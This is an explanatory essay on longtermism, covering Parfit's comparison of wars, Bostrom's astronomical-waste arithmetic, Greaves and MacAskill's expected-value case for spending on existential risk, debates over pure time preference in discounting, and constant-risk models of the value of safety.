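# Astronomical stakes and present sacrifice: does the size of the long-run future justify giving up welfare now for existential safety?

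## What is the argument from the size of the future?

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that improving the very long-run future is one of the main moral tasks of the present. The best-known argument for it rests on how many people could live in the future. Homo sapiens has existed for a little over 200,000 years and could last for hundreds of millions more, in which case nearly all the people who will ever live are still to come. Slightly raising humanity's chance of survival might then do more good than almost anything else the same money could buy, including medicine for children who would otherwise die this year. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and lawyers debate this argument in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

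### Three outcomes

The modern argument goes back to the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he believed most people would say the opposite.

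His reason was time. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. A war that leaves survivors interrupts a history that has barely started, whereas a war that leaves none ends it. If the whole possible history lasted a day, Parfit wrote, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. (Five thousand years out of a billion comes to about 0.4 seconds.)

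The comparison assumes that the surviving 1%, some eighty million people at today's numbers, would rebuild. If they never could, the two wars would be much closer in value. Philosophers use the term existential catastrophe for human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed 99% of people would be a horror without precedent, but it would not meet this definition unless the survivors were unable to recover, for example because they remained at subsistence forever. Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, usually stated per century.

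The comparison also assumes that a missing future is a loss, and Parfit expected two different groups to agree. Classical utilitarians would count the happiness that extinction prevents. They hold the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so extra happy lives add value. Other people care little about sums of happiness and a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would mourn the achievements that never came. Parfit needed this second group because he had argued earlier in the same book that classical utilitarianism leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion: a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He admitted that he had found no theory that avoids this result and solves his other puzzles about future people. His ranking of the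 wars therefore did not rest on the total view alone, though most of the arithmetic that later writers added to it does.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for people who exist or will exist anyway. The war that kills everyone is then worse than the war that kills 99% only because the last 1% die too. The empty future that follows doesn't make it worse, since nobody is there to miss out. Parfit (2017) called principles of this kind "deeply mistaken" because they imply that nobody would act wrongly if everyone chose to have no children and so ended human history. He appealed to what humanity's successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. A defender of the principles can reply that the absence of these achievements is no loss if nobody exists to miss them, and at that point the two sides are mostly stating different convictions.

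### The price of delay and the value of safety

Parfit put no figure on what would be lost if humanity went extinct. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starting from the loss caused by delay rather than extinction. Stars are now giving off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. Until such a civilisation exists, that energy is wasted and the lives it could have sustained are lost.

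Bostrom counted those lives for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains the Milky Way. The supercluster has roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ people, a little more than the Earth's present population, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If each person lived for a century, or about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, dividing 10²³ by that number gives about 3 × 10¹³ potential lives lost for every second of delay. Bostrom cautiously puts the figure at over ten trillion.

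Bostrom made the same count for minds that run on computers. By one estimate, a civilisation could use a single star to power 10⁴² operations per second, and a typical estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁷ or less. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, which raises the loss to about 10²⁹ lives per second. This count is 10¹⁵ times the first. A difference that large would undermine most calculations, but he argues that the exact numbers do not matter so long as they are huge.

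Bostrom argued that, given these figures, a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. A technology that brought settlement forward by one second would be worth more than ten trillion lives, which is more than any charity could achieve. But by his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

He did not set out the derivation, but it is short. Suppose that a settled civilisation produces value at a steady rate *v* per year until some fixed end date *T* years away. A delay of *d* years forfeits *v* × *d*. A rise of Δ*p* in the probability that settlement ever happens adds Δ*p* × *v* × *T* in expected value, that is, when one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Setting the two equal gives

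*d* = Δ*p* × *T*.

With *T* at one billion years and Δ*p* at one percentage point, *d* is ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the acceptable delay could be longer, which explains the word "over". This calculation assumes that the future is sure to arrive. If it has only a probability *p* of arriving, the delay loses less expected value, and the acceptable wait grows to *T* × Δ*p* / (*p* + Δ*p*), or nearly twenty million years when *p* is one half.

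The rate *v* cancels, and so does the number of stars. The ratio is the same whether each star supports ten people or ten billion, and whether they are biological or computed, because a larger population increases the losses from delay and from extinction in the same proportion. The ratio depends on how long the future lasts and how evenly its value is spread over time. If most of that value fell in the first thousand years after settlement and could not be postponed, a one-percentage-point gain in safety would justify only a much shorter delay. Population size matters again when someone compares safety with a very different kind of good, such as saving a life today.

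### Counting future people

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future, meaning everything after about a century from now, matter most in the most important decisions today. These decisions are how a society spends its money, how an individual donor spends theirs, and how a young graduate chooses a career. Greaves and MacAskill claim that in these decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. To show this, they need only establish that the largest expected benefit somebody can secure for the far future, without net harm in the near future, is many times the largest that anybody can secure for the near future.

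Nobody knows how many people will live in the far future, so the argument uses an expected number. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) compare this to a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3 even though no ticket pays £3. They then suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is 10⁷ centuries, which would contain 10¹⁷ lives, so a 0.1% chance of that future gives an expected 10¹⁴ lives, or a hundred trillion. Given these assumptions, this is a lower bound, because it leaves out every shorter future. The figure of ten billion lives per century is a guess. It is close to United Nations projections for 2100, but too high if birth rates keep populations shrinking afterwards.

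Greaves and MacAskill reach the same figure of 10¹⁴ using a different assumption, that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. This scenario gives the smallest figure of the six they borrow from the researcher Toby Newberry.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, lifespan of a mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
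| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The scenarios differ by many powers of ten, so the expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest scenario that a person takes seriously. A credence of 0.01% in biological humans filling the Milky Way contributes 10³² lives. Pessimism affects the total much less, since giving even odds to there being no future people only halves it. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, which is their main figure. They also use a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ for readers who put no weight on space settlement or digital minds.

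The restricted figure, 10¹⁴, deserves most of the attention. A sceptic can fairly object that the 10²⁴ figure depends entirely on remote speculation, since a one-in-a-trillion credence in the biological Milky Way scenario is enough to produce it. The objection is weaker against 10¹⁴ but still has some force, because that figure could come from either a certain million years of ordinary human life on Earth or a 0.1% chance of a billion years. The two have the same expected value, but someone persuaded by the first need not be persuaded by the second.

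### What a billion dollars might buy

A vast future gives us a reason to act only if we can change it, and the effects of most choices fade or become impossible to trace within a few generations. Greaves and colleagues answer with the analogy of a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the turf, gusts push it around and no nudge makes a lasting difference, but once it drops into a hole, it stays there. Extinction is one such hole and survival is a shallower one, so a nudge that changes which one the ball falls into has lasting effects.

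Greaves and MacAskill estimate what several such nudges cost. They compare them with insecticide-treated bednets, which on the figures they used save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of their paper gives the underlying reductions in risk from asteroids and pandemics.

| Spending | Cut in risk this century | Lives per $100 if 10²⁴ are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
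|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids ($1.2 billion) | 1 in 300 billion | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics ($250 billion) | 1 in 2.2 million | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Safety of advanced AI ($1 billion) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The last row shows the method most clearly. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of a catastrophe from advanced AI over the coming century at 0.1% or more, which they regard as highly conservative beside expert estimates of 1% to 10%. They suppose that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of these catastrophes. At these lower bounds, the spending reduces the absolute risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, that reduction is worth 10⁹ lives in expectation, at a cost of $1 per life. On the main estimate of 10²⁴ future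 lives, each dollar saves ten billion lives in expectation.

Saving the life of someone alive today costs thousands of times more than that dollar. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029* (2026) describes a $276 million grant for bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the charity evaluator expects to avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists averages of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved for its four recommended programmes. At 10¹⁴ expected lives, then, the billion dollars would save more lives in expectation than bednets unless its chance of averting catastrophe was below about 1 in 400 million.

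The gap between the two cost estimates is enormous, but they rest on very different evidence. GiveWell can check its forecasts against survey data, and its analysis of earlier campaigns in the same country found falls in malaria and child mortality broadly in line with its predictions. The middle half of its estimates for the new grant spans about a fourfold range. We can't use a survey to check whether a billion dollars removed a hundredth of the risk from AI. Greaves and MacAskill say that there is no hard quantitative evidence on that question and that they are relying on judgement.

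The paper's general conclusion understates how much the argument depends on the estimate of future population. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, bednets outperform asteroid detection by a factor of about 800 and slightly outperform pandemic preparedness. Only the AI figure still supports the argument, and it has the least evidence behind it. On these numbers, the case for strong longtermism therefore requires either a larger population estimate or reliance on the weakly supported AI figure.

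Even in the asteroid case, the best documented of the three, the cost per life depends heavily on the inputs. Greaves and colleagues put it at $400, while the table above implies over $3 million, although both assume 10¹⁴ expected lives. The lower figure is based on a $20 billion deflection system that halves a one-in-a-million risk of an extinction-level impact. The higher figure is based on a 1 in 150 million risk that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide will strike, since astronomers have tracked most of the dangerous objects. It also includes a 1% chance that such an impact would cause extinction, which preparation would lower by a twentieth. Both sets of assumptions are defensible, yet the resulting costs differ by a factor of several thousand. Greaves and MacAskill try to identify how pessimistic the inputs would have to be for the AI case to fail too. With 10¹⁴ lives, a catastrophe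 risk of 0.001% and spending that removes only 0.001% of that risk, $100 would buy 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on bednets. They call that combination of beliefs unreasonable, but concede that others dispute this.

### The premises

Put together, the argument needs at least these five claims.

1. Future lives count fully. Happiness in a million years' time matters as much as the same happiness now, so there is no pure time preference, which means counting welfare for less merely because it comes later. Bostrom thought that his conclusion could survive some discounting. Greaves and MacAskill think that even a modest positive rate would sink theirs.

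2. Extra lives add value. The total view says so, and so do some views that give weight to other things as well. Person-affecting views deny it.

3. The future is good on balance. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since people commonly suppose that most lives today are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide minimally decent conditions. Being able to provide them is no guarantee that it would.

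4. People alive now can reduce the risk, and the reduction lasts. A safer decade is worth little if catastrophe follows in the next one.

5. Expected value decides. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10¹⁴ lives ranks exactly where a certainty of saving 10⁹ would.

Some of the premises are easier to do without than others. Someone who rejects the claim about extra lives, or the claim that the future will be good, has no reason to accept a calculation that multiplies a survival probability by a number of happy people. Greaves and MacAskill offer such a person another argument. If advanced AI, or a dictator who controls it, could permanently fix the character of civilisation, then work that makes the outcome better would help vast numbers of beings who will exist in any case. This is a trajectory change, a lasting change in how good the future is rather than in whether humanity survives. It allows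 some people who reject the total view to accept the practical conclusion, but it relies on a still more speculative account of what present spending can achieve. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their treatment of very small probabilities may be essential, and they offer no comparable alternative for people who reject it.

The fifth premise implicitly relies on a sixth, that benefits to different people can be added together. Multiplying lives by probabilities and comparing totals requires this, but some moral theories limit such adding. They hold that small benefits to any number of people cannot outweigh a large benefit to one person. In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Karri Heikkinen concludes that these theories conflict so deeply with strong longtermism that longtermists would do better to argue against them than to adjust their own view. If so, the argument depends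 more on one's ethical outlook than Greaves and MacAskill claim.

### Money, attention and delay

Discussions of longtermism often fail to distinguish three sacrifices that people alive now might have to make if the premises hold. The numbers apply differently to each.

The simplest sacrifice is money. At $4,100 per life saved, moving a billion dollars from bednets to AI safety would leave about 240,000 deaths unprevented, if net programmes could absorb the sum at the same price. In return, the world would get a 1 in 100,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and otherwise no identifiable benefit. The argument implies that this exchange is worth making for the next billion dollars, but not necessarily for later billions. Greaves and MacAskill stress how little the world was spending when they wrote, with the only major foundation focused on AI risk giving it under $30 million a year. They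 are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney conclude that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view and leave open whether longtermist projects deserve a large share of society's resources.

The loss of attention to present problems is harder to measure. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review of a later book by MacAskill, objects that intellectual and material resources are zero-sum, so effort spent on distant descendants must come at the expense of the present. This is nearly right for individual careers. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a graduate who could train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher, and they argue that the second choice does more good in expectation.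 A graduate who follows their advice does not become a development economist. The objection is too strong for governments, because some of the work helps both present and future people. Stronger health systems, for example, would treat people who are sick this decade whether or not an extinction-level pandemic ever came.

Delay is a different sort of sacrifice from a donation that goes elsewhere, because it takes away something people would otherwise have had. Greaves and MacAskill measure benefits against a baseline in which the money or time is wasted, and they rely on options that do no net harm in the near future. Deliberately slowing medicine or AI might well do such harm, so their calculation does not straightforwardly justify it. Bostrom's ratio does appear to justify delay, even on a very large scale.

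But Bostrom's figure of ten million years counts only the lost time and assumes that nothing else goes wrong while humanity waits. Greaves and MacAskill report an estimate that humanity could expect to last at least 87,000 years if natural hazards were the only threat. At the lower end of that estimate, natural hazards add up to one percentage point of extinction risk in roughly 870 years. If the delayed technology would have removed those hazards, a delay of nine centuries could cancel all the safety it was meant to provide, and man-made dangers would shorten that period further. For someone who wants the largest number of good lives across all time, the ratio still favours safety over speed for any delay that people might realistically choose, which Bostrom put at years or decades. He accepted that speed would also matter for those who care mainly about people already alive, since many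 of them would die of old age during the wait.

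## Should welfare count for less because it lies far in the future?

The argument from the size of the future counts distant welfare in full. Economists who advise governments usually seem to count it for less, because they apply a social discount rate, an annual percentage by which a future benefit loses weight for each year of delay. At 5% a year, a benefit of £1 million a century from now justifies spending only about £7,600 today. If lives lost weight at that rate too, the far future would hardly matter. Whether lives should be discounted this way depends on why later benefits are given less weight.

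### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build the rate from a formula that they owe to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician of the 1920s:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*.

Here *r* is the discount rate on goods, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The rate of pure time preference, *δ*, is the annual rate at which welfare itself is discounted. The elasticity of marginal utility, *η*, measures how quickly the benefit of an extra pound falls as a person gets richer.

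In the survey of the debate by Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, the formula answers a question about sacrifice: how much consumption should society give up today to gain one more unit in *t* years? Call the amount *k*. The sacrifice costs *k* × *u*′(*c*₀) in welfare, where *u*′(*c*₀) is the welfare that one more unit brings at today's level of consumption. The later gain is worth Δ(*t*) × *u*′(*c*ₜ), where Δ(*t*) is the weight of welfare *t* years ahead. The exchange breaks even when

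*k* = Δ(*t*) × *u*′(*c*ₜ) / *u*′(*c*₀).

The weight Δ(*t*) falls at the rate *δ*. If people get richer, *u*′(*c*ₜ) also falls, at the rate *η* × *g*. Adding the two rates gives the formula.

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a way for people to find their own *η*. They imagine moving money from someone with £50,000 to someone with £20,000 in a leaky bucket, which loses part of it on the way. A person who thinks the transfer is worthwhile until the leak reaches 60% has an *η* of 1, which means that doubling someone's consumption halves the value of each extra pound.

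The growth term lowers the value of goods, not of the people who receive them. With growth of 2% a year and an *η* of 1, people a century from now will be about seven times as rich as we are, and £100 will add as much to their welfare as about £14 adds to ours, but a headache will hurt them just as much. If they turned out poorer than us, *g* would be negative and the term would raise the value of goods sent to them. A rich person's life doesn't matter less than a poor person's either. Rich people will pay more to stay alive, which offsets the lower value of each pound they pay.

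Greaves points out that the formula also holds only for small changes to a future that otherwise goes ahead. An existential catastrophe is about the largest change there could be. Tarsney argues in *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?* that even for climate policy, discount rates are at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations behind them. Comparing survival with extinction requires adding up the welfare in each possible future directly. The growth term then drops out, leaving *δ* as the part of the formula that can still reduce the weight of future welfare.

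### What a small rate does to a long future

Even a small *δ* has enormous effects when it compounds over millennia. The table below applies several rates to the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, treated here as ten billion lives per century for a million years. The fourth column shows how many undiscounted years would be worth as much as the whole discounted future. The last column recalculates the earlier example of $1 billion spent on AI safety.

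| Pure time preference per year | Weight of a life in 1,000 years | Weight of a life in 10,000 years | Value of the whole future, in present years | Cost per life, AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | $1 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 1/22,000 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5% | 1/147 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 200 | $5,000 |
| 1% | 1/21,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 100 | $10,000 |

On these figures, bednets, at about $4,100 per life, become the better buy once *δ* passes roughly 0.4% a year. The costs count only future lives and assume the catastrophe would strike immediately. If it struck fifty years from now, the last figure would rise to about $16,000.

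Larger future populations restore the case for safety only if they arrive soon. If humanity fills the Solar System a thousand years from now with 10¹⁹ lives per century, then at a discount rate of 1% a year those lives count for about 5 × 10¹⁴ present ones, more than enough to restore the case. If settlement takes ten thousand years instead, they count for less than a single present life. A longtermist who accepted a 1% rate would therefore care a great deal about how fast civilisation expands, whereas speed is almost irrelevant under Bostrom's ratio.

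### The case for counting welfare equally

The oldest objection to pure time preference appeals to impartiality: the value of curing a headache does not depend on what year it is. Greaves traces this argument through the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick and Ramsey. *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (Lloyd 2021) quotes Ramsey's verdict that such discounting is "ethically indefensible" and comes from a weak imagination. Critics of utilitarianism mostly agree, and John Rawls, perhaps the best known of them, found no grounds for discounting future well-being merely because it comes later.

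The economist Tyler Cowen added an argument that does not rely on an intuition about impartiality. Suppose that Sarah could live in this century or the next, that she would be slightly happier in the next, and that nobody else would be affected. At a *δ* of 1%, her life would have to contain 2.7 times as much welfare to make up for the century's delay. With a positive rate, an outcome can therefore rank lower even though it is better for the only person it affects.

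Time preference also gives strange results when applied to the past. If welfare counts for 1% more with each year one looks back, a death a thousand years ago was worse than 20,000 deaths today. Discounting only what lies ahead of the person choosing avoids this, but then people at different dates will disagree. At 1% a year, someone choosing now should save one person a century ahead rather than two people two centuries ahead. Anyone who looks back from the later date and gives equal weight to past and present will think the choice was wrong, and the person making it can foresee this. The Oxford philosopher John Broome regards this kind of incoherence in policy as irrational. Greaves is less severe, since foreseeable regret is arguably not as bad as making a plan that one expects to abandon. The objection is weaker still between generations, because the person who makes the choice and the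 person who later disagrees with it are different people.

Some economists defend a positive *δ* on technical grounds. Welfare over an infinite future may have no finite total, which makes such futures hard to rank. But as Partha Dasgupta points out, in Greaves's account, any positive rate solves this problem, however small. Greaves's example, 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, would have no practical effect on the figures in the table above.

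Kenneth Arrow objected that a zero discount rate could oblige people to save over two thirds of their income for their descendants. Cowen and Parfit answered that future welfare can be as valuable as present welfare without anyone having a duty to maximise the total. This separates how good an outcome is from how much people must give up to bring it about, whereas a single discount rate combines the two. Someone who finds the sacrifice excessive can therefore limit the duty without claiming that a person's suffering matters less because she was born later.

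### Nordhaus, Stern and the evidence of the market

People prefer good things sooner, and many economists think governments should respect this preference. The dispute became heated after Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government, which recommended immediate and widespread cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, an American economist who favoured a more gradual policy, objected to the review's discount rate. Greaves gives the inputs used to calculate that rate.

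| | *δ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Present value of £1 million of damage in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £249,000 |
| Nordhaus | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | £7,600 |

Nordhaus argued that the discount rate on goods should be taken from markets, where real returns on investment clustered around 6%. Even if the true rate were as low as 4%, Stern's assumptions about growth and *η* would require a *δ* of 2.7%. Nordhaus thought Stern was imposing his own ethics on people whose saving and borrowing showed that they disagreed.

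Pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 percentage points between the two rates. The rest comes from growth and *η*, so a large part of the disagreement is about how sacrifice should be divided between richer and poorer people. The growth term would still explain most of the gap even if Nordhaus's *δ* were 1.5%, the figure Mogensen (2019) gives in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*. Nordhaus's case for discounting goods at a high rate therefore applies only partly to the value of human survival.

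Market returns do matter to someone choosing between investments. If a factory earns 6% a year and a sea wall earns 2%, future people may be better off if we build the factory and they use the returns to move inland. This reasoning does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to spend the returns.

The appeal to public preferences has a different weakness, which is that borrowing and saving mostly reveal how people weigh their own later welfare against their own present welfare. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) points out that someone who thinks satisfying preferences is what matters has a reason to respect impatience within a life, but that this reason does not extend to trade-offs between different people. The economist Stephen Marglin held that a democratic government should represent only its present citizens, while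 Arthur Pigou, a generation earlier, called the state a trustee for the unborn as well. Market data can't settle that disagreement, because the unborn, whose claims are in dispute, don't take part in today's credit markets.

Surveys of experts make it easier to separate ethics from forecasts. Drupp et al. (2015) asked 197 academics who had published on discounting about *δ*, *η* and future growth separately, and concluded that official guidance on long-term projects needed to change. According to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the British government set *δ* at 0.5% in 2020 and justified this by the median answer in a survey of experts. Although that rate is low for evaluating a railway, it reduces the value of the next million years to two centuries' worth of present welfare. It would also leave the AI spending in the earlier table slightly worse value than bednets.

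### Partiality towards the near

Most people think it is acceptable to care more about their own children than about strangers, without believing that strangers matter less. Two philosophers have recently used this idea to defend pure time preference.

Lloyd's defence begins with a woman trapped in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days and the other 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people he has asked would stop the first. A discount rate of about 0.26% a year is enough to give this answer. He holds that nearness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives, even though a later death is no less bad.

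The survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick, which Lloyd re-examines, 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in a hundred years would be as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in a hundred years to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Some of that discount could reflect doubt that the programme would work as promised.

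To explain why a date should create a duty, Lloyd starts from the region of space and time that a person can still affect. Two people who act five days apart can influence nearly all the same events, while somebody who acts seventy years later cannot influence anything that happened in between. Lloyd argues that sharing the burden of this influence is a relationship, somewhat like friendship, and can create special obligations. This will not persuade many people who think dates are irrelevant, because the overlap in what people can influence is just a consequence of the dates. The argument also applies only to moral agents, as Lloyd accepts. Bednets mainly save young children, who may not yet be moral agents in the relevant sense, so it may not strengthen the duty to save them.

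Lloyd thinks the duty never fades to nothing. It could never be right to save one person today rather than a billion people later, however far in the future they live, so the weight of a distant life must level off at some floor above zero. The case for existential safety then depends on how high that floor is. Lloyd uses a favourable estimate that preventing an engineered pandemic costs $7 per future life saved, against $3,500 per life saved with bednets. On these figures, a donor should buy bednets if the floor is below about 1/500 of the weight of a present life, and Lloyd finds such a floor reasonably plausible.

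But a floor reduces the value of the far future by a fixed factor, however long that future lasts. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, the AI spending costs $1 per life, and bednets do more good per dollar only if the floor is below about 1 in 4,100. If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, the floor would have to be below 1 in 40 trillion. Lloyd's floor cannot be that low, because his judgement about the billion people, together with his assumption that the duty grows in proportion to the number saved, implies a floor of at least one in a billion. His view can therefore favour bednets on modest estimates of the number of future lives, but not on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴.

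Mogensen considers a more familiar kind of partiality, toward kin. The next generation contains our children, the one after it our grandchildren, and each later generation is less closely related to us. Stern, who rejected pure time preference, called this the "only ethical argument for positive *δ*" that has some force. Parfit had already argued that concern for kin adds to the concern we owe everyone, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger alive today.

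Mogensen accepts that limit and shows how strict it is. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, one relative alive today would count for as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now. Under this limit, that is permissible only if the relative also counts for as much as 1,710 strangers alive now, which seems to him excessive clan loyalty. Kinship also gives no reason to prefer one stranger to another because of when they live. A donor in London choosing between children in Congo and people in the far future may not be closely related to either.

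Mogensen thinks that the limits largely cease to apply when humanity acts as a whole. If two mothers can rescue two of three drowning people only by working together, they have most reason to save their own two children, although neither has a special tie to the other's child. In the same way, the world community might owe more to the next generation than to later ones. This could affect how much the world as a whole should spend on safety, but it has little bearing on what the individual donor Greaves and MacAskill began with should do.

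### The chance that nobody will be there

Stern instead discounted future welfare only because it might never occur. He thought that welfare counted equally whenever it occurred, but he set *δ* at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity would go extinct for reasons unrelated to climate change.

A constant extinction hazard of 0.1% a year gives a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand. If every year has the same value, the expected future is worth about 1,000 present years (1/0.001). An expected future of a million years at a constant hazard therefore requires a hazard of about one in a million a year.

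Applying this discount to the 10¹⁴ lives in the earlier calculation would count the risk of extinction twice, because that figure is an expected number and already allows for the chance that humanity dies out. The figure may still be too high. With ten billion lives per century, Stern's hazard gives an expected 10¹¹ future lives, a thousand times fewer.

Nobody knows the true hazard, and averaging over the possibilities changes the result. The American economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that if several constant discount rates might be correct, averaging the weights they produce gives an effective rate that falls over time towards the lowest of them. For someone who gives equal credence to a hazard of 0.1% a year and one of 1%, the effective rate falls towards 0.1%.

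| Years ahead | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 1% | Average survival | Effective annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99% | 99.45% | 0.55% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | 18% | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | about 0 | 0.002% | 0.11% |

By the thousandth year, nearly all the remaining probability of survival comes from the safer hypothesis. A safer hypothesis can dominate the expected length of the future even when one thinks it unlikely. A 1% credence that the hazard is only one in a million a year adds 10,000 years to the expected future, ten times the total one would expect if Stern's figure were certain. As with the population estimates, the total depends mainly on how much credence one gives to the most favourable case.

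Weitzman's method is more controversial when applied to money. Christian Gollier pointed out that comparing projects by their expected value at the end rather than at the start makes the effective rate rise over time instead of fall. Greaves finds broad agreement that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, but not about why. This puzzle does not affect the table above, because averaging survival probabilities is ordinary probability theory. Official guidance had adopted falling rates for goods by the early 2000s. The British Treasury's 2003 guidance recommended 2% for effects between 126 and 200 years away and 1% beyond that, while a 2005 French report recommended 2% for everything beyond 30 years.

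A similar calculation applies to uncertainty about ethics. Someone might be 90% confident that the right rate of pure time preference is 1% a year and 10% confident that it is zero. If they average the weights these rates imply, a life ten thousand years away gets a weight of 0.1, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at the 1% rate alone. Greaves notes that economists have hardly explored this approach, and some philosophers reject it because they think people should act on the moral view they find most likely. If averaging is right, though, pure time preference threatens longtermism only for people who are almost certain of it.

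People can reduce an extinction hazard, unlike every other reason for discounting, and this matters for policy. Weitzman's calculation treats the hazard as an unknown constant. If it really is constant, making one century safer may only help humanity reach the next, when the hazard returns to its usual level. This is why a high hazard limits the value of safety in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*.

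## Is cutting existential risk worth more when the risk is high or when it is low?

A simple model that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out, and that Thomas Adamczewski and David Thorstad extended, implies that a lasting high risk does not raise the value of safety this century and may greatly lower it. Yet people who believe that humanity is in great danger usually treat the danger as a reason to spend more on safety. Some estimates of the danger are very high. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants in a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by then.

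### The constant-risk model

Suppose that every century of human existence has the same value *v* and carries the same probability *r* of existential catastrophe. Suppose also that catastrophe always means extinction, so nothing of value follows it. If a century counts only when humanity gets through it, this century contributes (1 − *r*)*v* in expectation, the next (1 − *r*)²*v*, and so on without end. The whole future is then worth

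*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20%, the sum is 0.8*v* + 0.64*v* + 0.512*v* + …, which equals 4*v*. At a risk of 0.2%, it equals 499*v*.

Now imagine that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in later centuries alone. The probability of getting through this century rises by *f* × *r*. Getting through is worth this century plus everything that may follow it, *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which simplifies to *v*/*r*. So the cut is worth

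*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The starting level of risk cancels out, so halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20% or at 0.2%. If the risk instead falls by an absolute amount *f*, from *r* to *r* − *f*, the probability of survival rises by *f* and the gain is *fv*/*r*, where *v* is the value of one century of human life. This gain is larger when the starting risk is lower.

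| | *r* = 20% | *r* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 4*v* | 499*v* |
| Value of getting through this century | 5*v* | 500*v* |
| Halving this century's risk | 0.5*v* | 0.5*v* |
| Cutting it by 0.1 percentage points | 0.005*v* | 0.5*v* |
| Removing it | *v* | *v* |

Removing one percentage point of risk is worth a hundred times as much in the safer world, but that world has only 0.2 points to remove, compared with 20 in the more dangerous one. These differences cancel exactly, so removing the risk is worth one century in both.

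If the risk stays high, surviving this century is worth little because the survivors face the same danger in the next. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has about an even chance of lasting three centuries and an 11% chance of lasting ten. Preventing this century's catastrophe therefore adds five centuries on average, including the present one, rather than the million years or more in the earlier calculations.

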